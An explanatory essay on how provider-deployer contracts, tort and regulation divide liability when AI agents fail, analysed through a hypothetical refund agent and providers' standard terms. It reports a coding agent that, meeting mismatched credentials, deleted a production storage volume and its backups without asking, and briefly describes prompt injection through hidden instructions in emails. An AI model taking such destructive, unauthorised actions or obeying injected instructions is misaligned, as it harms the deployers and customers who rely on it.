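# How contracts between AI model providers and deployers divide responsibility when agents fail

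## The parties and the tools of a contract

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions through software tools, such as sending an email or paying a refund, with little or no human approval of each step. Most organisations that deploy agents did not train the underlying language model but rent it under a contract from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. When an agent causes harm, who bears the loss depends largely on that contract. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agents, nearly all of which ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

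### Who has a contract with whom

The provider is the company that trains a model and sells access to it. The deployer is the organisation that puts an agent built on the model into use; provider terms call it the customer. Sometimes a firm between them, the integrator, builds the agent product on the provider's model. Users are the deployer's staff or customers who give the agent tasks or otherwise deal with it. An outsider is a person or firm that the agent harms and that has no contract covering the harm.

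Some legal texts use these words differently. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the provider the "developer", uses "deployer" only for the firm in the middle and calls the organisation at the end of the chain the "user". The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, distinguishes model providers, providers of finished AI systems and deployers, so an integrator can be a "provider" under it.

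In the simplest arrangement, the deployer buys access to the model and builds the agent itself. A deployer may instead buy a finished agent from an integrator, and then only the integrator has a contract with the provider. If the model fails, the deployer claims from the integrator, which must try to recover the money from the provider under different terms. *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes another structure, in which the deployer signs directly with the suppliers of the AI tools and separately hires an integrator to assemble them. Many companies like this structure because their privacy and security rules favour keeping data inside their own systems. However, it allows the tool suppliers and the integrator to blame each other when the agent fails.

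An accident in April 2026 shows how long the chain can get. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to the AI Incident Database's report (2026), the agent encountered mismatched login credentials during a routine task and, instead of asking for help, deleted a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The deletion wiped the live database and all its backups in nine seconds. The OECD's entry on the incident (2026) records a 30-hour outage for PocketOS and its customers. Those customers bought from PocketOS, with Anthropic, Cursor and Railway further up the chain.

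### Agents, safety failures and the refund-agent case

Staufer and colleagues counted a product as an agent only if it could work with little oversight, break a broad goal into steps and pursue it, change things outside the conversation, and handle incomplete instructions. In practice, they looked for at least three uses of tools without human help, and for permission to both read from and write to a computer. They excluded agents that do one specialised job. That restriction matters less for contracts, since an agent that only handles refunds can still lose a great deal of money.

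The distinction Reed and colleagues draw between setting a goal and choosing the means matters more. A person sets the goal, and the agent works out the steps, carries them out, and can change them as new information comes in. The deployer has therefore approved the purpose of the work without seeing or approving the action that causes the damage.

A safety failure is an agent action that causes harm and that the deployer did not intend or authorise. If a company instructs its agent to mislead customers and the agent does so, the company has committed a wrong, but this is not a safety failure. An outage is not a safety failure either, even if it is costly. An agent may be technically able to do things it is not authorised to do. For example, a company may give an agent the power to pay any refund but authorise it to pay only refunds that customers are due.

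In a hypothetical case, a travel company pays a provider $600,000 a year for access to a model and uses it to build an agent that handles refund requests. One night the agent wrongly pays out $4 million. It also exposes customers' records, and those customers claim $2 million from the travel company. They have no contract with the provider, and their booking terms do not cover leaked records, so they are third parties for that harm. The two losses total $6 million, or ten years of fees.

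Such agents are already on sale. On 30 November 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced customer-service agents that process refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

### Four causes of the same loss

The refund agent could have failed because of a defect in the model. For example, the model might misread a common fare rule and approve refunds on used tickets. The provider controls the model's design, training data and built-in safeguards, and the travel company can neither inspect nor repair them. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, connect this to a well-known principle in the economics of law: the party that can avoid an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. On that view, AI suppliers should pay for defects. Gabison and Xian observe that suppliers resist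 this because they cannot anticipate how customers will use the system and so cannot quantify the risk. Providers and deployers argue over this when they negotiate the contract's warranty.

The deployer could have caused the same payments by configuring the agent badly. The travel company might have set no nightly limit on refunds, or given the agent access to every booking record when it needed only one at a time. The legal news site Above the Law points out that the deployer chooses which systems the agent connects to and what instructions it receives, and a provider will say that the deployer should be responsible for those choices.

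A third party might also have attacked the agent through content it reads. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and the model treats them as commands. Staufer and colleagues cite security researchers who found such weaknesses in 2025 in Comet, Perplexity's browser agent. In the refund case, the hidden text could sit in an ordinary complaint email. The provider can train the model to resist such instructions, and the travel company can limit what the agent can do in case the training fails. A contract that deals only with the faults of its two parties does not clearly cover harm caused by an attacker, who will usually be impossible to sue.

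The provider may also have changed the model. In this case, the agent passed all the travel company's tests in March, but in April the provider released an update that interprets the same instructions more broadly. The update may be better for most customers and still make the travel company's safeguards ineffective. This differs from a defect because the travel company's complaint is that nobody warned it or gave it time to test again. Mayer Brown recommends a joint process for approving material changes to model versions, and a right to move to another supplier if a model's performance changes materially.

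The causes of an agent's failure are easier to separate in a contract than in an investigation. TechSpot reports that Jer Crane of PocketOS attributed the company's data loss more to the systems around the model than to the model's own behaviour. Railway's software allowed a single command to erase a volume and its backups without confirmation, the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and access tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach the live system from the test system. The loss would probably have been smaller if any one of these conditions had been absent. Mayer Brown generally advises that whoever has the right and the practical ability to make a decision should bear more of the risk of its consequences, but concedes that many causes of failure lie outside any one party's complete control. Staufer and colleagues note that the company supplying an agent-building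 platform cannot foresee every use of it, while the deployer cannot inspect the model.

### What each clause does

A warranty is a contractual promise that a service has a stated quality. If the provider had warranted that the agent would pay only refunds due under the fare rules, the travel company could claim its $4 million by proving that the promise was false, usually without proving that the provider was careless. A disclaimer can remove promises, including those the law would otherwise read into the contract, such as a promise that a service is fit for its purpose. According to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), suppliers commonly sell software "as is" and disclaim responsibility for its accuracy and reliability.

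An indemnity is a promise to pay for claims that third parties bring against the other party to the contract. It could cover the customers' $2 million but not the travel company's own $4 million. In OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the indemnity for a model's output covers claims that the output infringes someone's intellectual property, so it would not cover a claim about leaked travel records. It also lapses in six situations, including when OpenAI's customer disabled or ignored safety features.

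A liability cap sets the most that one party can owe the other under the contract. Clifford Chance finds that technology suppliers typically cap their liability at the fees the customer pays. With a cap of one year's fees, the travel company could recover at most $600,000 of its $6 million loss, even if the provider were entirely to blame. The cap creates no duty to pay, so if a disclaimer has removed the only promise the provider broke, the company may recover nothing. Many contracts also exclude categories of loss, such as lost profits, before the cap applies. The parties can agree on a higher cap, called a super cap, for particular risks.

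In a service level agreement (SLA), the provider promises a measured level of performance, usually the share of time that a service is available. If the provider misses that level, the customer gets a service credit, which is a discount on future bills. On the night of the refunds the model answered every request promptly, so the travel company would get no credit under a typical SLA. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) compares agents with outsourcing, where a contractor takes over a business process and backs its staff's work with warranties, indemnities and service levels. The firm finds that off-the-shelf agent contracts typically promise only availability. The parties could measure something closer to the harm, and Mayer Brown suggests the share of tasks that an agent completes, how often it hands over to a person and how often someone has to redo its work.

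A suspension right allows a party to halt a service without breaking the contract, but it is not a reliable safeguard because the party may choose not to use it. If the provider has the right but no duty to cut off the travel company's access, it can see payments going out all night and do nothing without breaching the contract.

These clauses have to be read together. A broad indemnity gives little protection if a low cap applies to it, as does a strict warranty if the contract excludes the kind of loss that a breach would cause. The terms on offer today mostly leave the deployer responsible for what its agent does.

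### Contract, tort and regulation

A contract binds the parties who made it and, with some exceptions, only they can enforce it. A party can sue as soon as the other breaks a promise, even if no one has been harmed yet. For example, if the provider had promised the travel company a record of the agent's actions, failing to deliver it would be a breach. But a party that has lost nothing will rarely win much in damages.

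Tort law covers wrongs between people, whether or not they have an agreement with each other. The main branch here is negligence, which makes a person pay damages if they owed someone a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused foreseeable harm. Anyone owed the duty can sue, but normally only after the harm has happened. Some product liability rules go further and make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect, however careful it was. Gabison and Xian think negligence may suit AI agents better as the agents become more autonomous, because their work becomes more like a service than a product.

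The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law, applied these ideas to AI in a legal statement of July 2026. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* reports the statement's conclusion that contract will generally be the main basis for dividing liability within an AI supply chain, and that negligence is the main basis for claims where there is no contract. A careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, while the developer of a general-purpose model mostly will not be liable for uses it could not foresee. On this reading, the travel company's customers could claim against it much more easily than against the provider. The statement does not bind any court, and very few such cases have come to trial.

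The cause of the failure matters in tort as well. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the Taskforce thinks a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses an AI system, unless the system was obviously dangerous or they should have prevented the misuse. They could be liable for harm the system causes by acting autonomously, unless nobody could have foreseen it. A prompt injection doesn't fit either description neatly, because a stranger supplies the instruction and the agent carries it out.

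Regulation is a set of duties that the state imposes and a public authority enforces. The authority can demand tests or records before any accident, and it can act without a complaint from a victim. A data protection regulator could investigate the travel company over the exposed records even if no customer sued, and the company could not avoid this by pointing to its contract with the provider. The law can also determine which firm holds which role. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that under the EU's AI Act, a firm that changes an AI system's purpose so that the system becomes "high-risk" takes on the provider's legal duties.

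Reed and colleagues argue that regulators have traditionally assumed that the firm they hold responsible knows the risks of its activity and can control them. With an agent, however, much of that knowledge and control lies with companies further up the supply chain. Reed and colleagues would keep the firm using the agent mainly responsible, but extend some duties to the developers and integrators who shape the risk.

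A contract between the provider and the travel company can settle which of them finally pays the $2 million, but it cannot cancel the customers' claims or guarantee that the customers will be paid. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about the limits of contract and adds that when several parties could each reduce a harm, any party that the rules leave without exposure will invest too little in preventing it.

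## What providers' standard terms say about agents

A deployer that does not negotiate gets the provider's standard terms. It can accept them by clicking a button or, in Anthropic's case, by starting to use the service.

### Responsibility for an agent's actions

The OpenAI Service terms of 13 November 2026 have a section on "dots and related agentic features" that places duties on the customer but none on OpenAI. The customer decides what access, authority and instructions to give the agent, and is responsible for the actions it takes and the content it shares. The customer must also supervise the agent in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences, including by setting limits and reviewing what the agent does. If the agent buys something, the customer is responsible for the transaction and must promptly raise any error with its bank or payment provider.

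A company that builds its own agent on OpenAI's API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model, may fall outside that section, but this makes little difference. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, its main contract for businesses, the customer is responsible for all activity under its account and "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". A model acts by producing text that other software carries out as a command, so an instruction to pay a refund is an output. The clause therefore covers $4 million in payments made on an agent's instructions, as well as a chatbot's answers.

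Under the Services Agreement, a business is generally bound by the edition of the Service terms in force when it last signed an order or renewed, unless it starts using a newly added service. A company that renewed in March 2026 could still be working under terms older than the November edition.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* have no section on agents but lead to the same result. The customer is responsible for all activity under its account. Before using an output, the customer must also judge whether it suits the intended purpose and whether a person should review it.

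Amazon and Google now name agents in some of their terms. In May 2026, AWS added terms for AgentCore Payments, a service that routes payments between AI agents, third-party wallet providers and sellers. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, developers who use the service must put their own security safeguards in place, take sole responsibility for monitoring transactions, and accept full liability for transactions and disputes. ConductAtlas also reports that in October 2026 Google Cloud extended its list of prohibited uses, which includes high-risk activities, to cover "AI Agents" as well as its cloud services.

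*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) found the same pattern in coding tools. Two researchers independently read 14 documents covering nine tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, which PocketOS was using when it lost its database. They sorted the clauses by how they dealt with ownership, liability, data and delegated use, and discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed. Across the nine tools, the documents gave users rights in the output but made them responsible for whether it was correct and lawful. GitHub requires Copilot users to make sure the tool's suggestions do not break the law or infringe anyone's rights. Replit goes further and makes users cover any loss it suffers from their use of its platform.

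Treude mainly criticises these documents for treating an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent, however much the agent did on its own. Under them, a user whose agent rewrites a whole program overnight has the same responsibility as one who accepts a single suggested line of code. Treude thinks this made sense when a person closely supervised the tool, and leaves open whether it still does.

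The study is weaker evidence about business contracts, because most of the documents were terms for individual users. For Anthropic, the researchers read the acceptable use policy and the consumer terms, whose cap can be as low as $100. The only AWS document was a service level agreement from 2023. Treude did not aim for exhaustive coverage, and the researchers last checked the documents in February 2026, nine months before OpenAI's current Service terms.

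### What the provider promises about the model

Anthropic's standard terms contain almost no promises about the model. Each side warrants that it has authority to enter the contract and that doing so does not break its own corporate rules. Anthropic supplies the service and its outputs "as is" and disclaims any promise that they are accurate, complete or free of errors.

OpenAI promises slightly more. It warrants that its services will match their documentation "in all material respects" if the customer uses them as the agreement allows. This warranty appears in both the May 2025 agreement and the version for US government customers, which the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, approved in April 2026.

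The value of the warranty depends on what OpenAI puts in its documentation. If the documentation explains how a model will pass a request to a payment tool, the deployer can hold OpenAI to that description, but if it warns that the model makes mistakes, the deployer has no claim when the model makes one. The agreement's definition of documentation also doesn't specify a date, so OpenAI could argue that the version online at the time of the accident applies, rather than the one the deployer read before buying.

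Beyond what its documentation says, OpenAI does not promise that its services will meet the customer's requirements or that it will fix defects. Such terms are not specific to AI: the tracker ConductAtlas counts similar clauses at 292 of 352 platforms, including Netflix, in *No warranty that Services will meet Customer requirements* (2026). Model providers have largely reused the standard terms of online services for software that can spend a customer's money.

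Even a documentation warranty is unusual in AI contracts. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* compares AI vendors' contracts with those for other online software, using data from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts as fair. Only 17% of the AI contracts contained a documentation warranty, against 42% of the software contracts, and 17% included a promise to comply with all applicable laws, against 36%. The contracts differed less on liability caps. The vendor's liability was capped by 88% of AI vendors and 81% of software vendors, and the customer's by 38% and 44%.

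These figures are only a rough guide. Mack describes the AI contracts as "a sampling" and does not say how many there were, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap is due to chance. The article dates from March 2025 and covers AI vendors in general, most of which do not train large models. It gives the share of vendors that have a cap but not the size of the caps, which Mack writes are often below industry norms. Mack has also been chief executive of TermScout, which has a commercial interest in showing that buyers need help to find fair contracts.

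### Caps, indemnities and beta features

Anthropic and OpenAI both cap liability at the fees the customer paid over twelve months. For the travel company, the cap is $600,000, or less if it signed up within the past year. ConductAtlas's record shows that the OpenAI agreement in force since January 2026 keeps this cap and still excludes indirect losses.

The caps protect both the customer and the provider, but neither company's cap applies to indemnities, and the customers' indemnities cover far more than the providers' do. The providers cover claims about intellectual property. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, the customer covers third-party claims related to its applications, its inputs and outputs, or use that breaches the agreement. Almost any lawsuit that named OpenAI over the travel company's refund agent would be related to one of the company's applications.

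Anthropic's customers have a narrower obligation than OpenAI's. They cover claims related to data they supplied or to use that breaks Anthropic's rules. Unlike OpenAI's clause, Anthropic's exempts them to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of the law or breach of the agreement.

The providers limit their liability further for beta features, which they release for testing before general use. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap its liability for these at $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is lower. OpenAI accepts no liability for them, and ConductAtlas found this clause in the January 2026 agreement too.

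Deployers can easily come to rely on such features because companies sometimes offer new agent tools as previews first. AWS kept the "Preview" label on AgentCore Payments until September 2026, according to ConductAtlas. If the travel company had connected its agent to its payment system through an Anthropic beta feature, the cap on its claim could have fallen from $600,000 to $1,000.

### The refund agent under Anthropic's terms

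Suppose the travel company rented its model from Anthropic on standard terms, and a defect in the model made the agent approve refunds on used tickets. The company wants its $4 million back.

The company has to identify a promise that Anthropic broke. Anthropic gave no warranty of accuracy and disclaimed fitness for purpose. It did promise to obey the laws that apply to its service and to process data as a separate addendum requires, but neither promise concerns which refunds an agent pays. The company's contract claim therefore fails, and there are no damages for the $600,000 cap to limit.

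The company could sue for negligence instead, arguing that Anthropic trained or tested the model carelessly. It would have to show that Anthropic owed it a duty of care, even though the company had agreed to check the outputs itself. Anthropic's liability limits also expressly apply to negligence.

One of those limits excludes indirect and consequential losses, including lost revenue. The travel company would argue that the refunds were a direct loss because the money came straight out of its account. Anthropic could reply that refunding a used ticket is lost revenue, or that the loss resulted from the company's own decision to let the agent make payments. The terms do not settle this, so an arbitrator would have to decide. Even if the company won on every issue, it would receive at most $600,000, or 15% of the refunds.

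The travel company has a better argument about the exposed booking records. Anthropic promises to keep its customers' inputs and outputs confidential and to protect them from unauthorised disclosure. Anthropic would answer that it returned the records only to the travel company's software, which then sent them to strangers. An arbitrator who rejected this defence would still have to apply the liability cap.

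The travellers whose records leaked can claim their $2 million from the travel company, and Anthropic's indemnity would not cover the claim because it applies only to intellectual property. If the travellers also sued Anthropic, the travel company would probably have to defend Anthropic and pay any judgment against it, because the company supplied the booking records and its indemnity covers claims related to data it provided. This obligation has no cap. The exceptions for Anthropic's own conduct do not mention negligence, so the company might have to pay even if the travellers proved that Anthropic had been negligent.

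### The refund agent under OpenAI's terms

Against OpenAI, the travel company can rely on the documentation warranty, but only for some failures. If the model misread a fare rule, the error probably did not contradict the documentation, and the claim would fail as it did against Anthropic.

Suppose instead that the documentation described a setting that makes the model wait for a person's approval before using a payment tool. If the travel company had switched the setting on and the model had paid the refunds without waiting, OpenAI would have broken its promise that the service would match its documentation.

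OpenAI could still defend itself by pointing to its disclaimer of liability for "Customer Content", which the agreement defines to include the model's outputs, such as the command to pay a refund. The travel company would reply that this reading leaves the warranty with almost nothing to cover. The agreement does not resolve the disagreement, because it makes the general "as is" statement subject to the warranty but does not repeat that qualification in the sentence about customer content.

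If the travel company overcame this defence, it would have to show that the $4 million was a direct loss, as it would against Anthropic. OpenAI allows claims for indirect losses in a few situations, including gross negligence, breach of its own security measures and breach of confidentiality. The exposed records might fall under confidentiality, although OpenAI could also argue that the travel company's software disclosed them. The cap would still apply to a breach of confidentiality. It limits OpenAI's total liability, so $600,000 is the most the travel company could recover for the refunds and the records combined.

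| Cause of the $4 million loss | Most the company could recover from Anthropic | Most it could recover from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The model misread a fare rule | Nothing for breach of contract | Nothing for breach of contract |
| The model ignored a documented approval setting | Nothing for breach of contract | $600,000, if the loss is direct |
| The provider was grossly negligent | $600,000, unless the law overrides the cap | No limit in the contract |

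The travel company also bears the travellers' $2 million under OpenAI's terms. If the travellers sued OpenAI, the travel company would have to pay OpenAI's legal fees and any damages, because the refund agent is the travel company's application. In the ordinary case, where a model misreads a rule, the travel company bears the whole $6 million under either contract and may have to pay the provider's costs too.

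### What buyers with bargaining power change

Large customers can negotiate their terms, though their contracts are usually confidential. The versions of providers' terms for US government customers are public. The US government version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which dates from 2025 or earlier, has a warranty that the standard terms lack. Anthropic promises that its services "have been developed and are intended to operate" in line with their model cards, which describe a model's abilities, tests and limits. It also promises that the overall security of the services will not materially decrease.

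The model card warranty is weaker than it first appears. Anthropic could keep its promise by intending a model to behave in a certain way, even if the model did not. A model card may also report how often the model fails at a task, and a failure of that kind would be consistent with the card. An agency whose agent misread a payment rule would have an argument, though not a strong one, while the travel company has none.

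Anthropic's terms also exempt federal agencies subject to the Anti-Deficiency Act from the customer's duty to indemnify. The Act bars agencies from committing money that Congress has not provided, and an indemnity is an open-ended commitment.

For government customers, OpenAI replaces the customer's indemnity with warranties. The agency promises that its applications will not give rise to third-party claims against OpenAI, and if such a claim arises, OpenAI can seek damages for breach of that promise. The change still helps the agency, because OpenAI's liability cap applies to an ordinary breach of warranty but not to indemnities. The agency's exposure falls from an unlimited amount to about a year's fees, unless it was grossly negligent or acted wilfully.

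In both government versions, the cap does not apply to fraud or where the law forbids it. OpenAI's cap also does not apply to personal injury or death caused by its negligence, while Anthropic's is lifted for such harm only if there was gross negligence or wilful misconduct. None of these exceptions would cover $4 million in mistaken refunds. Even the US government, one of the largest buyers in the world, can recover no more than twelve months' fees when the cap applies, and it gets no warranty that an agent will act correctly.

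These contracts are imperfect evidence of what bargaining can achieve. OpenAI's government addendum says the parties changed terms because they conflicted with procurement law, so many of the concessions reflect legal limits on what an agency can sign. Anthropic's model card warranty looks more like the result of negotiation, since a rule against open-ended spending would not require it.

Private buyers can pay more for enterprise options with higher caps on the provider's liability and limits on their own, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. An article in the National Law Review advises customers to set the cap at a multiple of the fees and, if possible, to seek an indemnity for biased or inaccurate outputs. The article says a vendor may refuse the indemnity, and suggests using the refusal as leverage to negotiate duties to detect errors or involve a person in decisions.

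A cap of three times the annual fees would raise the travel company's limit to $1.8 million, still less than a third of its loss. But under Anthropic's standard terms, the higher cap would not help a contract claim over the refunds, because Anthropic still would not have broken any promise. A buyer in the travel company's position should negotiate the warranty before the cap.

### The case for the standard terms

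Providers have a good argument, based on price, against covering customers' losses in full. If one in a hundred customers like the travel company lost $6 million each year, a provider that covered those losses in full would need to charge each customer about $60,000 more, or a tenth of the fee. It would also need reserves in case one faulty update harmed many customers at once. Customers who only use the model to draft text that their staff check would not want to pay for the risks of other companies' refund agents.

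Providers can also point to the deployer's control over the agent. OpenAI's section on agents opens by stating that the customer decides what access and authority to give the agent, then immediately makes the customer responsible. Mack reports that vendors also argue that a rigid warranty is hard to enforce because a model's behaviour is probabilistic.

One objection to disclaiming responsibility for an agent's performance is that vendors sell agents to work without review. Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026) accepts that it made some sense to disclaim the accuracy of a chatbot's answers, because customers knew they had to check them, but says that with an agent the customer is paying for a correctly completed task. The firm asks how customers can rely on agents when their developers "refuse to stand behind their performance".

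The duty to review is hard to reconcile with how companies use agents. Anthropic requires customers to evaluate outputs before using them, but a refund agent sends the money as soon as the model produces the command. The travel company could have a person approve each refund, but it would lose much of the saving it bought the agent for. Faegre Drinker recommends including the time spent on human review when calculating whether an agent saves money. Treude writes that the more work users automate, the harder it is for them to check.

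The argument from control is convincing when the deployer configured the agent badly, but much weaker when the model has a defect the deployer could not see or when an update changes how the model responds to its instructions. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement requires it to notify customers of an update only if the update materially reduces what the service can do, so it would not have to notify them of one that makes a model act more broadly. The standard terms assign responsibility the same way in all these cases. But a nightly limit on refunds would have reduced the loss whatever its cause, so the travel company cannot fully rebut the providers' argument.

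Faegre Drinker proposes that vendors run the agent themselves and sell the finished work as a service, with the same responsibility for quality as an outsourcing contractor. If a vendor refuses, the firm would add measures such as error rates, accuracy and turnaround time to the software contract. The travel company might get the vendor to promise that no more than one refund in a thousand would go to someone not entitled to it. The company could then prove a breach from its own payment records without showing why the model failed, but it could still recover at most $600,000 unless it had also negotiated a higher cap.

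## Why a contract cannot list every safety duty

Even a buyer with enough bargaining power to rewrite the warranty and raise the cap could not write a contract that covers every way a refund agent can go wrong. Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not say what each party must do in every situation that may arise. *Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 1999) lists three explanations economists usually give: the parties cannot foresee every event, writing terms for all the events they do foresee would cost too much, and a court can enforce only terms that depend on facts it can check.

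### What the parties cannot foresee, write or prove

Suppose an airline collapses overnight and thousands of its passengers ask the travel company for refunds. The fare rules do not mention insolvent airlines, so the company's AI agent treats each request as an ordinary cancellation and pays it. Neither the model provider nor the travel company thought of this when they signed, though they could have. Tirole's *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (2008) treats thinking ahead as effort that parties limit, so they rely on rules of thumb and leave gaps. Finding those gaps takes longer when an agent reads messages from the public, because anyone can send it a new kind of request.

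Terms also cost money to write. *AI and the law* (2024) models this with the sale of a used van, where the buyer can pay a lawyer to write terms about possible faults. Each term saves money on later disputes, but each costs more than the last because the lawyer deals with the obvious gaps first. Eventually, another term would cost more than it saves. For the travel company, a nightly limit on refunds takes one sentence, while a clause for every combination of airline, fare and reason for cancelling would take months to negotiate. Providers can spread the cost of a general term over thousands of customers, but not the cost of a clause about fares, which a hospital would not use.

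Both parties may also know something that neither can prove, which economists call a fact that is observable but not verifiable. The travel company's engineers may see that the April version of the model makes more mistakes with refunds than the March version did, and the provider's engineers may know that they skipped a round of testing. But an arbitrator would hear two experts disagree about a system that can answer the same request differently each time. A clause requiring "thorough testing" would therefore not help the travel company much, even if both sides knew what it meant.

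### Who decides what the contract leaves open

When a contract has no term for a situation, someone still has to decide what happens. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) distinguishes the specific rights a contract lists from residual rights of control, which cover everything else. In its example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer and then learns that a second print run would be profitable. The contract does not mention a second run, so the owner of the printing press decides whether it happens.

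In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) define ownership solely as the right to exclude others from using an asset. An owner who dislikes how someone works with the asset can dismiss that person, while a customer of the firm that owns it can only stop dealing with the whole firm. So if the travel company thinks the provider's safety team is careless, it cannot replace the team and keep the model.

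The provider holds most of the residual rights over a hosted model, which runs on servers the provider controls. Unless the contract specifies otherwise, the provider decides when to update the model, how much computing power to use for each answer and which safeguards to run. Grossman and Hart add in a footnote that a right to audit may itself be a residual right. This matters for hosted models because the provider also decides what its servers record, which limits what anyone can later prove.

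The travel company has residual control over its own booking system and payment account. It can withdraw the agent's access to either at any time, even if the provider objects. The refund agent needs both companies' assets, so either company can stop it. However, only the provider can change how the model behaves.

A deployer can regain some of this control through a specific contractual right, such as a promise that the same version of the model will stay available for a year. It can also run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, on its own servers. Then nobody, including the provider, can change the model without the deployer's consent, even to repair it. If the provider discovered that a new kind of hidden instruction fooled the model, a travel company using a frozen version would stay exposed until it agreed to switch.

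Grossman and Hart describe this trade-off in general terms. Giving one party more control makes its investments safer, because it can rely on having the asset later, but weakens the other party's reason to invest. The better arrangement depends on whose investments matter more. The travel company invests in tests and limits that suit one version of the model, and an update can make them useless, but only the provider can retrain the model.

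### The hold-up problem

The provider may have too little incentive to invest in safety even when both companies would gain from the work. Suppose that extra training would stop the model from misreading fare rules and save the travel company $500,000. Both companies could see the improvement once it existed, but they cannot describe it in advance or prove to an arbitrator how much work went into it, so their contract does not mention it. If the provider does the work, it can withhold the improved version until the travel company agrees to pay more. The two split the gain equally, so the provider receives $250,000.

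If the training costs 2, the provider does it and makes a profit of 0.5. If it costs 3, the provider would lose 0.5, so it skips the training, even though spending 3 to save 5 would have left the two companies better off by 2 together. The same happens with any improvement that costs between 2.5 and 5. Economists call this the hold-up problem, because once the provider has spent the money, the travel company can hold out for a share of the benefit.

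Paying in advance doesn't solve the problem. If the travel company paid 4 at the start, the provider could keep the money, skip the training and claim to have done it, and no arbitrator could tell.

An integrator can make the problem worse. Hart and Moore imagine a chef who could learn, at a cost of 100, a new cuisine worth 240 to a tycoon who dines on a yacht. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the two split the 240 and the chef earns 120, which covers the cost. If the skipper owns it, the chef must reach agreement with both the tycoon and the skipper, earns only 80 and does not learn the cuisine. Similarly, if the travel company can reach the model only through an integrator it cannot replace, a three-way split leaves the provider with about 1.7, so the provider refuses even the training that costs 2.

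The equal split is an assumption. A provider with thousands of customers sets a price rather than bargaining with each of them, and it might capture more or less than half of the benefit. The result also depends on the provider gaining nothing from the training itself. If better training saved the provider 1 in support costs whether or not the travel company paid more, the provider would gain 3.5 in total and would spend the 3 on training.

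Safety work on a model mostly benefits the customer, and contracts protect that kind of investment poorly. *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting* (Che and Hausch, 1999) studies investments that help the investor's trading partner rather than the investor. According to Tirole, it shows that under some conditions, if the parties are free to renegotiate, even the best contract does no better than having none.

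### Paying for speed and completed tasks

The travel company might try to get better work by paying a fee for each refund request the agent completes and a bonus for speed, since its own software can measure both. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why this can backfire. When a job has several parts and the employer rewards only those it can measure, the worker moves effort away from the rest. The paper's main example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

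Suppose an integrator has ten weeks of engineering time for the refund agent. A week spent on speed lets the agent complete 2,000 more requests, each worth $1 to the travel company. A week spent on accuracy prevents $5,000 in wrong refunds. If the travel company pays the integrator 50 cents for each completed request, including wrong refunds, a week on speed earns the integrator $1,000 and a week on accuracy earns it nothing. The integrator therefore spends all ten weeks on speed, and the travel company gets $20,000 of benefit instead of the $50,000 it would get from ten weeks on accuracy.

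In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the harder it is to measure one part of a job, the weaker the rewards should be for the parts that compete with it for attention. The best contract may pay a fixed sum regardless of the measured results. A fixed fee would remove the integrator's reason to favour speed, but would also give the integrator less reason to work hard.

In their model, an employer can also keep some payment for results in two ways. The first is to restrict what the worker may do. For the refund agent, this could mean limiting the size of any payment it makes without approval. The second is to give the measurable and unmeasurable parts of a job to different people. The travel company could pay the integrator for each completed request and pay a separate firm a fixed fee to check a sample of the refunds.

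Better measurement is another answer, but a partial one. Tracking how often staff redo the agent's work, as Mayer Brown suggests, would catch some of the wrong refunds but not a weakness that no one has exploited yet. An agent that attackers could easily fool shows no errors from that weakness until one of them tries, so a contract that pays for completed tasks and a low error rate still draws effort away from protection against rare attacks.

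### Cutting costs without breaking the contract

A supplier can also save money on anything the contract does not mention. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines when a government should hire a private firm to run a service such as a prison. The firm decides whatever the contract leaves open, so it can cut costs, for example by hiring fewer guards, without asking permission or breaching the contract. To be paid for improving quality, it must negotiate with the government.

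Suppose the integrator runs a second model that checks each refund before the agent pays it. Removing the check would save the integrator $50,000 a year in computing but add $200,000 a year to the travel company's expected losses. If the contract promises only a working refund agent, the integrator can remove the check and keep the whole saving. Suppose instead that the integrator could build a better check for $50,000 that would save the travel company $80,000. If the two companies split that saving equally, the integrator would receive $40,000, which is less than the check costs, so it would not build the check.

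In the paper's notation, a supplier who puts effort *e* into cutting costs saves *c*(*e*) and reduces the value of the service by *b*(*e*). The supplier chooses the effort that maximises *c*(*e*) − *e*, but the best choice for both sides would maximise *c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*) − *e*. Hart and colleagues assume that the harm from a saving never exceeds the saving, and note that this excludes cases such as failing to train prison guards. The assumption also excludes the refund check, because removing the check costs the travel company four times what the integrator saves.

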